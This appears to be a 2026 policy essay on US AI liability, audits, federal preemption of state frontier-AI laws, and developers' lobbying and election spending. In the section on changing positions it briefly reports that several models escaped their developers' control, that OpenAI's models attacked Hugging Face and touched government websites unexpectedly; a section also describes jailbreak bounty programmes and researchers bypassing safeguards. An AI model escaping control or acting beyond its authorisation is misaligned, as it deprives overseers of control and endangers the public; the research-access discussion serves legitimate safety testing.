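The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its product was certified at the time, unless the claim involved intentional misconduct. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

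An outside check is worth more than a document the developer writes about itself, but the protection was much broader than in SB 3444. It covered any AI product, ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, and even reckless conduct. It also protected companies that used a certified product. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified self-driving software it uses but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer.

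The committee thought this would give companies a reason not to look for problems after certification. It also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if a product it approved caused significant harm, but that wouldn't compensate the victims.

Consumer groups and the technology industry both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn fees from such lawsuits, argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the bill shut industry out of the certifying organisations.

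In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence of carelessness. This would have changed little, because a victim suing for negligence already has to produce that evidence. It might have ended a few weak cases early, but it would have given developers little reason to pay for certification.

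The revised bill stalled in committee that May, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. CalMatters' *SB 813* shows that the 2026 versions no longer included the presumption. The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 leaves audits voluntary and gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for recognising qualified assessors.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do much the same. A careful developer can show the jury its audit, and a victim can argue that the auditor missed something. This seems the fairest of the arrangements, although it may not persuade many companies to volunteer for audits. Illinois avoids that problem by making audits compulsory.

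### A narrower federal bill

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from claims over errors an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office denies that this is blanket immunity, on the grounds that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give.

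The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) calls for more useful disclosure than SB 3444 did. A developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, including those that users don't normally see. It would also have to warn professionals about known weaknesses. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw, it would have 30 days to update the documents. If it missed that deadline, it could be sued for later harm caused by the delay. The Act would never protect reckless or wilful misconduct.

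Suppose a doctor uses an AI product that fails to flag a dangerous drug interaction, and a patient is injured. If the developer had warned that the product was unreliable on drug interactions, the doctor could have checked the prescription elsewhere, and the patient could sue the doctor for not doing so. Disclosure could realistically prevent harm here because the person who reads it also decides whether to rely on the product.

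But if the doctor acted reasonably, the patient might get nothing from anyone. The bill's definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. So the protection would cover many of the mistakes that negligence law is meant to deter, and the developer can usually fix them more easily than the doctor can. A fairer version would let the patient sue the developer whenever the doctor was not at fault.

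The RISE Act has little to do with catastrophes such as terrorist attacks, because it covers licensed professionals using AI to serve clients. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

| Bill | What the developer must do | Claims the developer could avoid | Conduct not protected | Outcome |
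|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Catastrophes of specified kinds | Intentional or reckless | Never left committee |
| California SB 813, original version | Have the product certified privately | Any injury or property damage | Intentional | Dropped in April 2025 |
| California SB 813, final law | Nothing; an audit counts as evidence | None | n/a | Signed in September 2026 |
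| RISE Act | Publish technical details and known weaknesses | Errors when licensed professionals use the product for clients | Reckless or wilful | In committee in June 2026 |

### Auditors who can't be sued

Zweifel-Keegan noted that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included a liability shield for verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act keeps one. After a disaster, nobody could sue a licensed organization for losses connected with a model it had assessed, however careless the assessment was. The clause doesn't cover the developer or the unlicensed auditors who would do the yearly compliance audits.

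The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by *willful misconduct*. The U.S. House of Representatives took its definition from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, where the term means something worse than recklessness. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $2 billion would have no claim if no one was killed or injured, even if the assessor had lied.

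Suppose an assessor signs a favourable report without reading a file that shows the model's safeguards failing. If the safeguards fail again after release and people die, their families have no claim against the assessor, because not reading the file was only careless. If the assessor read the file and hid it, the families might have a claim. But they couldn't demand the assessor's records until the assessor had had a chance to ask for dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. They would probably need a whistleblower or a government investigation to learn of the file before then.

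There is a reasonable argument for giving assessors some protection. An assessor might earn $10 million a year from a developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion in harm. If the assessor were liable for all of it, a fair insurance premium would be $100 million a year, ten times its income. It could operate without full insurance and go bankrupt after a disaster, but many of the few qualified people would refuse to work on those terms. Fathom, which supports the bill, would benefit from this immunity if it obtained a licence.

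Some of the strongest support for holding auditors liable comes from the technology industry. In a letter opposing AB 1405, a state bill on AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA said auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes the letter. The groups also wanted auditors to protect trade secrets, so they may have been thinking of harm to developers as much as harm to the public, but their argument for liability applies to both kinds of harm.

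The threat of losing a licence can't replace the threat of a lawsuit, because it works only if someone discovers the mistake, and lawsuits are one way mistakes are discovered. Congress could limit liability instead of removing it. If an assessor were liable for negligence up to five times its yearly fee from the developer, the assessor in the example could owe at most $50 million. It could probably insure against that, and the insurer would have a reason to check the assessor's work. That amount would cover only a small fraction of the victims' losses, so they would still need to be able to sue the developer.

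### Researchers who test without permission

Outside researchers face a different legal problem. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may require getting past its safeguards, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. The developer can close the researcher's account, which may end the project. It could also threaten to sue for breach of contract or under US laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. Lawsuits against honest researchers seem unlikely, but the possibility may still deter a graduate student without a lawyer, who has much more to fear from these terms than a criminal using a false name.

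In March 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and other signatories published an open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbor for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A promise not to sue does little to help researchers who have lost access to the model, and the letter also asked for fairer access. Independent reviewers would help decide who could test a model, so that companies couldn't simply choose friendly evaluators or suspend critical ones.

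California's working group also supported legal protection for such research in 2025, although one of its report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had co-written the proposal behind the letter. SB 53 didn't include this protection.

Companies have since offered narrower protection through bounty programmes, which pay people to find flaws. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for ways around its safeguards, with rewards of up to $15,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous biology questions. It vetted applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. These programmes let researchers do work that the ordinary terms forbid. But the company chooses the researchers and the questions, and may control what they publish, so the programmes are less useful for studying a problem the company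 would prefer to ignore.

Developers reasonably object to a wider promise because they cannot tell whether someone extracting instructions for a virus is a scientist or a terrorist. If anyone could claim to be a researcher after being caught, the protection would help attackers. A law could reduce this problem by covering only people who register beforehand, collect no more dangerous material than they need and report their findings to the developer first. It would also have to let them warn other developers and publish their conclusions without the working instructions.

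## Should states or Congress set the rules?

Either Congress or individual states could set the rules for disclosure, audits, liability and the protection of outside researchers, and that choice often decides who supports a bill. Suppose a developer expects ten states to require separate yearly audits costing $3 million each. It might support a single, stricter federal audit costing $10 million a year if the same law ended the state audits, because it would save $20 million a year. A safety group might also like the federal audit but oppose the bill because it would prevent states from requiring more later.

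The argument is often about whether a federal law should be a *ceiling*, which stops states from going further than Congress did, or a *floor*, which sets a minimum that states can exceed.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt at preemption would have blocked state rules while adding almost no federal ones. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt. Future of Privacy Forum reports that negotiators cut the period to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

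Supporters tried again that November. The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025) called the new attempt "AI amnesty" for companies that break the law. In a letter opposing it, Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, pointed to Utah, which passed an AI disclosure law in 2024 and updated it in 2025 to cover mental-health chatbots. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition argued that overriding state AI laws would leave employees with few violations to report, even if Congress passed the AI whistleblower protections it was considering.

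President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

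Butler seems right that the order can't repeal anything by itself, but federal pressure can work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had decided the cases. In Utah, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Legislators in both states may have had other reasons. Illinois passed its frontier law anyway, about six months after the order.

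### The June draft and its critics

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered more in return, including federal disclosure rules and audits. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". Both the ban on state enforcement and the federal rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

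According to the official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, states would have kept laws that apply to everyone, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, and rules on how people use or deploy AI. But many state laws don't separate development from use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. A company could have argued that such a law regulates development, even though its purpose is to protect users.

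Much of the opposition came from people who wanted to keep state rules:

- The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no". They said it would block responsible state laws and benefit a few very rich companies at workers' expense.
- Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "disastrous" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. It also doubted that the government would hire enough staff to enforce the federal rules.
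- A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court to attack state laws.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

The bill's three-year block on state rules for AI development did not win over NetChoice, a technology trade group. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By contrast, the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but thought states should keep leading on AI rules.

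### The narrower clause, tested on Illinois

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override fewer laws. The House text bars any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate users and apply their general laws.

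The June draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. AB 2013 would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that had objected to the June draft, backed the new bill after this change, according to Trahan's office.

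Illinois's duty to hire a yearly auditor would do worse:

| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long | Would the Illinois audit duty survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Regulate AI models or systems, with exceptions | Ten years, later five | Almost certainly not |
| December 2025 order | Nothing directly; it threatens lawsuits and funding | No fixed period | Yes, unless a court strikes it down |
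| June 2026 draft | Specifically regulate model development | Three years | Mostly not |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Impose new duties on developers in three areas | Permanently | Almost certainly not |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Not stated | Yes, if it counts as more protective |

The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft would not override the Illinois law, while DLA Piper thought it could override all three state frontier laws. DLA Piper's reading fits the draft's wording better. An Illinois auditor would check, for example, whether a company ran the tests it had promised before releasing a model, and those tests happen "prior to its deployment", in the draft's words. The part of the audit that checks how the company monitors the model after release might have survived.

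The FRONTIER Act names third-party auditing, so Illinois would have little room to argue. Its best argument would be that a duty passed in 2026 isn't "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a judge who relied only on the text might take Illinois's argument seriously. Congress should delete or define "new".

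Under the FRONTIER Act, large companies would still face a federal audit, and the Illinois attorney general could opt in to help enforce it. But the act and the Illinois law cover slightly different companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need no audit at all, because its spending falls below the federal threshold of $1 billion.

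Timing is a bigger problem, as ARI complained, because preemption would start immediately. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its safety framework rules that day, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a press release archived by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready. That would fix the problem and add almost no burden for developers, which already follow the California rules.

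ARI also fears that the clause could reach laws about patients and consumers. The part on incident reporting supports this concern, because it covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", not just frontier models. A developer of diagnostic software could argue that a state can't make it report dangerous errors to a health agency. Limiting the clause to frontier models would remove that argument.

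Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to freezing state rules even temporarily. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December, according to Keith. The FRONTIER Act's clause has no expiry date, so his objection applies more strongly to it than to the June draft.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

OpenAI wants a national standard but also supports reaching it through state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. Each law would include incident reporting, independent audits and a safety framework with published risk assessments. Lehane warns that adding more would create a patchwork and draw resources away from safety, especially at start-ups. He also thinks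 states shouldn't make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews.

The plan has already had some success, since it gives states a model to copy while Congress is stuck. But if states had to copy each other, Illinois would have mirrored California and would have no audit requirement, which Lehane now considers essential. His concern about start-ups is weak because all three laws spare them the heaviest duties. His point about technical reviews is better, but none of the three laws requires state officials to test models.

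In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only if it enacts a "rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to the specific jobs Congress had taken over, and companies that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

The FRONTIER Act meets part of this condition. It overrides state law only in named areas, and its adequacy assessments and emergency orders go beyond anything the states require. But it falls short of Anthropic's framework, which would cover models trained with less computing power and require outside evaluation sooner. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October doesn't meet the condition either. It drops the power to block a release over a missing evaluation, so by the standard Anthropic set in June, it would be too weak to justify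 overriding the state frontier laws.

### How much of a patchwork there is

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't be expected to follow dozens of different rulebooks. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). For frontier safety there are three such laws, and they are very similar:

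| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
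| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Filings on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |

A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule. If it discovers an incident at noon on Monday, it can send a report to all three states by noon on Thursday and meet every deadline. It can write one framework that covers every required topic, and one auditor can do the work Illinois requires. The duplication takes some staff time, but the laws don't impose conflicting requirements.

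CCIA's chief economist put the benefits of preemption much higher, estimating in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. So roughly 94% of the saving depends on state laws slowing adoption as much as CCIA assumes. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, including many that the FRONTIER Act would leave in place, so it doesn't show how much that bill would save.

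CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives a better example of conflicting requirements. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it. The frontier laws contain no such conflict yet, but they could diverge. New York's new office can write further rules, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Companies would face a real patchwork if ten states each insisted on their own auditor and their own standard, but the patchwork argument for overriding the three existing laws is mostly a prediction.

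Relying on the strictest state also raises a democratic objection. A few legislatures effectively set rules for the whole country, even though voters in other states didn't elect them. This is a reason for Congress to act, but not a reason for it to choose weaker rules.

### A federal minimum

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that protect people more. She hasn't released the full text. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a testing and audit bill that also sets a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

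It can be hard to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law gives companies 15 days to report any loss of control, and a state gives them 72 hours but requires a report only if someone is injured. The state rule is faster but misses near-accidents. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state's, although a company could easily obey both. Butler told the December panel that ordinary legal doctrine already handles direct conflicts between state and federal requirements. Under a simple test based on that idea, courts would strike down a state rule only if a company could not obey both it and the federal rule.

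A federal floor gives developers much less of what they want from preemption, since any state could still add duties. Some might stop supporting federal audits as a result. Congress could reduce that risk by making states accept a federal report or audit wherever it covers what they require, while letting them ask for more. California already allows something similar for incident reports. Such a federal rule would remove most duplicate paperwork, but developers would still face the risk of new state demands.

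Any such law would probably need Trump's signature, and his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its March framework. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

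## Why have positions changed, and does self-interest explain them?

AI developers asked for far more regulation in 2026 than they had two years earlier, while trade associations and investors changed much less. The developers' shift could be explained by new evidence of danger, a wish for one national rulebook, or hope of commercial advantage. A company can act for all of these reasons at once, and its argument for a rule can be sound even if it expects to profit.

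### How positions moved from 2024 to 2026

| Group | Disclosure | Testing and audits | Liability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments instead of state rules (August 2025); backed SB 53 once it was law | Proposed compulsory federal tests and yearly audits (June 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); backed the liability shield in SB 3444 (2026) | Large move on disclosure and testing |
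| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 (September 2025) | Proposed compulsory outside evaluation (June 2026) and evaluators inside companies (November 2026) | Preferred penalties after a catastrophe to prior review of safety plans (July 2024); opposed SB 3444 (2026) | Large move on testing, with a partial retreat in its October 2026 draft bill |
| Google | Signed the EU code but took no position on SB 53 (2025) | Agreed to voluntary federal testing (May 2026); Demis Hassabis called for third-party testing (by September 2026) | Not established | Some move on testing |
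| Meta | Refused to sign the EU code (July 2025); took no position on SB 53 | Signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits (September 2026) | Argued that SB 1047 would discourage open models (2024) | No clear move on binding rules |
| Trade groups | CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless amended (September 2025) | TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress objected to the Illinois audits (2026) | The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice urged a veto of SB 1047 (2024) | Little |
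| Investors | Not established | Not established | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Not established |

A group whose position is marked "not established" may still have spoken on the issue. But Lehane did not mention who should pay for harm when OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules in September 2026.

Positions have changed most clearly on disclosure and testing, where a company can roughly predict its costs. It can't roughly predict the cost of lawsuits after a catastrophe, so the pattern is at least consistent with self-interest. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 doesn't fit that explanation, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too.

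People can also support "regulation" without supporting a particular rule. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how several AI leaders spoke out around 30 November. Amodei named specific legal duties, and only his statement comes close to something Congress could vote on. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, endorsed a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

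### Whether new dangers changed minds

OpenAI attributes its own shift to the evidence. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some California bills after "the recent jump in capabilities". Capabilities had certainly jumped since the fight over SB 1047, and several models had also escaped their developers' control. Keith (2026) also reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI's models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the models saw only public information.

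The timing fits this explanation only partly. OpenAI published its blueprint in June 2026, before it knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the blueprint. The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found might have prompted it. OpenAI's support for SB 53 is harder to explain by danger, because it came just after Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic's October draft is even harder to explain that way, because the company had seen several alarming incidents since June, including its own, yet it offered Congress a weaker bill than the one it had outlined before they happened.

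The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September would also burden it less than they first appear to. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require developers to hire an auditor, and AB 1864 requires only gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. Only SB 1119, which requires risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots, would put substantial duties on a company like OpenAI, and it addresses children's safety rather than catastrophic risk. OpenAI's call for compulsory federal testing is better evidence of a real change in its position, since it would have to submit its own models.

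Trade groups saw the same incidents and mostly kept their positions, but they might have done so even if the evidence was strong. Most of their members don't train frontier models and may know less about the danger, and an association with hundreds of members will usually change its position more slowly than a company with one chief executive.

### Whether companies mainly want one rulebook

A desire for uniform rules explains OpenAI's 2025 letter to California and its "reverse federalism" plan fairly well, but Anthropic's behaviour less well, because Anthropic endorsed state laws one at a time without waiting for a national standard.

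Anthropic's October draft bill complicates this because it would limit state law. In June, Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* contrasts the two positions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said some members of Congress won't pass an AI law unless it also restrains regulation. He said the draft kept children's protections, whistleblower laws and state liability law, and that Anthropic would revise it to preserve more state power over evaluators and shutdowns.

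Cimino's argument was plausible in October, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Mowshowitz answers that a first draft shows what a company is asking for, so it is a strange place to put concessions. The election should help settle this, because Anthropic will have less reason to offer broad preemption once Democrats take over Congress, even though Trump can still veto a bill. If the company still offers it, a single rulebook will look more like a goal than a concession.

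### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. This can happen through strict rules that keep competitors out, or through lenient ones that protect the companies from blame.

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules out of self-interest. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained in May 2025 that the company exaggerated legitimate worries, and in October accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought its lobbying threatened start-ups. He made the same charge about the fixed costs of Amodei's November 2026 plan.

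Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a related charge in September 2026, after Amodei had asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson said companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes his best-known line in full: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The line is usually shortened to "moat-digging", meaning building defences against competitors, which can wrongly suggest that he called safety rules alone a moat.

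The usual reply is that revenue thresholds exempt small companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties in the state laws, so the rules wouldn't stop anyone from starting a company. But they would burden mid-sized developers more than large ones. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with $600 million in revenue would spend 1.7% of it on compliance, about 33 times the 0.05% that a developer with $20 billion would spend.

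Even that burden is small compared with the cost of competing. If the mid-sized developer spends $1 billion on AI, compliance adds 1%. Sacks's argument is therefore weak against disclosure and audits, but stronger against a rule that delays every release, because a delay hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

Lawmakers could also lower the thresholds that exempt start-ups. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic's June framework would already lower the computing threshold, though not the revenue one. A start-up might reasonably want Congress to make its exemption hard to remove.

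In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, existing rules haven't done much to protect the leading developers from competition. But falling costs would also give those developers more reason to want such protection.

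### The antitrust exemption

An agreement between AI companies to slow down deserves more suspicion than a safety rule does. Competitors that agree to release models less often can spend less on training and sell old ones for longer, which is what a cartel would want. Companies worried about losing control of AI would want the same agreement, so readers couldn't infer the motive from its terms alone.

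Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected that "commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which is evidence against the idea that the big developers were jointly seeking one.

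But Amodei had identified a real uncertainty. Mondaq notes that a 2014 government policy lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but may not settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Accounts differ on what the companies wanted. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver", while Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

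If the government sets the pace by law, competitors don't have to agree on it privately. Amodei's November plan relies more on this approach, so it is less open to Ferguson's objection than the September proposal was. It doesn't resolve Sacks's complaint about costs.

### Capture through weak rules

SB 3444 and Anthropic's October draft are better examples of possible capture than SB 53, because they would have reduced developers' legal accountability. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that business interests seemed to have won, and that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

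Charlie Bullock offers another explanation in comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse after the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and after the June suspension. That motive is still self-interest, but it isn't an attempt to hold back competitors, and people who care about safety might share the concern.

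Developers may also support moderate rules, such as a federal testing law, to avoid harsher ones. By October 2026 they faced lawsuits, a bill to ban superintelligence and an FTC investigation into consumer harm. Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

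Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That seems the right response to the risk of regulatory capture. If companies write self-serving rules, legislators should get drafts from people outside those companies rather than give up on regulation.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

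Most of what companies have said so far fits more than one explanation. Their reactions to future events could be more revealing:

| Event | If the company mainly fears the danger | If it mainly wants one rulebook | If it mainly wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress offers strict rules that states may exceed | It supports them | It loses interest | It supports them only if rivals suffer more |
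| A national rule costs the company more than its rivals | It still supports the rule | It still supports the rule | It opposes the rule |
| Better tests show the danger is smaller than feared | It asks for lighter rules | It changes little | It keeps any rule that hurts rivals |

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act could provide the first of these tests, since her outline lets states go further than Congress.

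Private lobbying would be even better evidence. The draft Anthropic was offering Congress, which became public only because Politico obtained it, was noticeably weaker than the framework Anthropic had published. Federal lobbying reports must list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. A proper comparison would match each company's public statements with the amendments it requested on the same bill. Congressional offices could make that possible by publishing the drafts companies send them.

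### Election spending

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates.) The network wants a single national approach to AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million | June 2026 |
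| Sources tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $100 million | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit in the rival network | $20 million in February, about $40 million in total by September | February and September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, personally | A super PAC in the same network | $1 million | July 2026 |
| Meta | A California super PAC | $20 million | February 2026 |
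| Meta | American Technology Excellence Project, for state elections | $45 million | February 2026 |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The firm is evidently Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the network's main donors. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) gives Meta's plans and Anthropic's first pledge. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports Amodei's gift.

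*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its gift couldn't be used on elections. That limits the gift's direct effect on elections, but a group that uses Anthropic's money for other work can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

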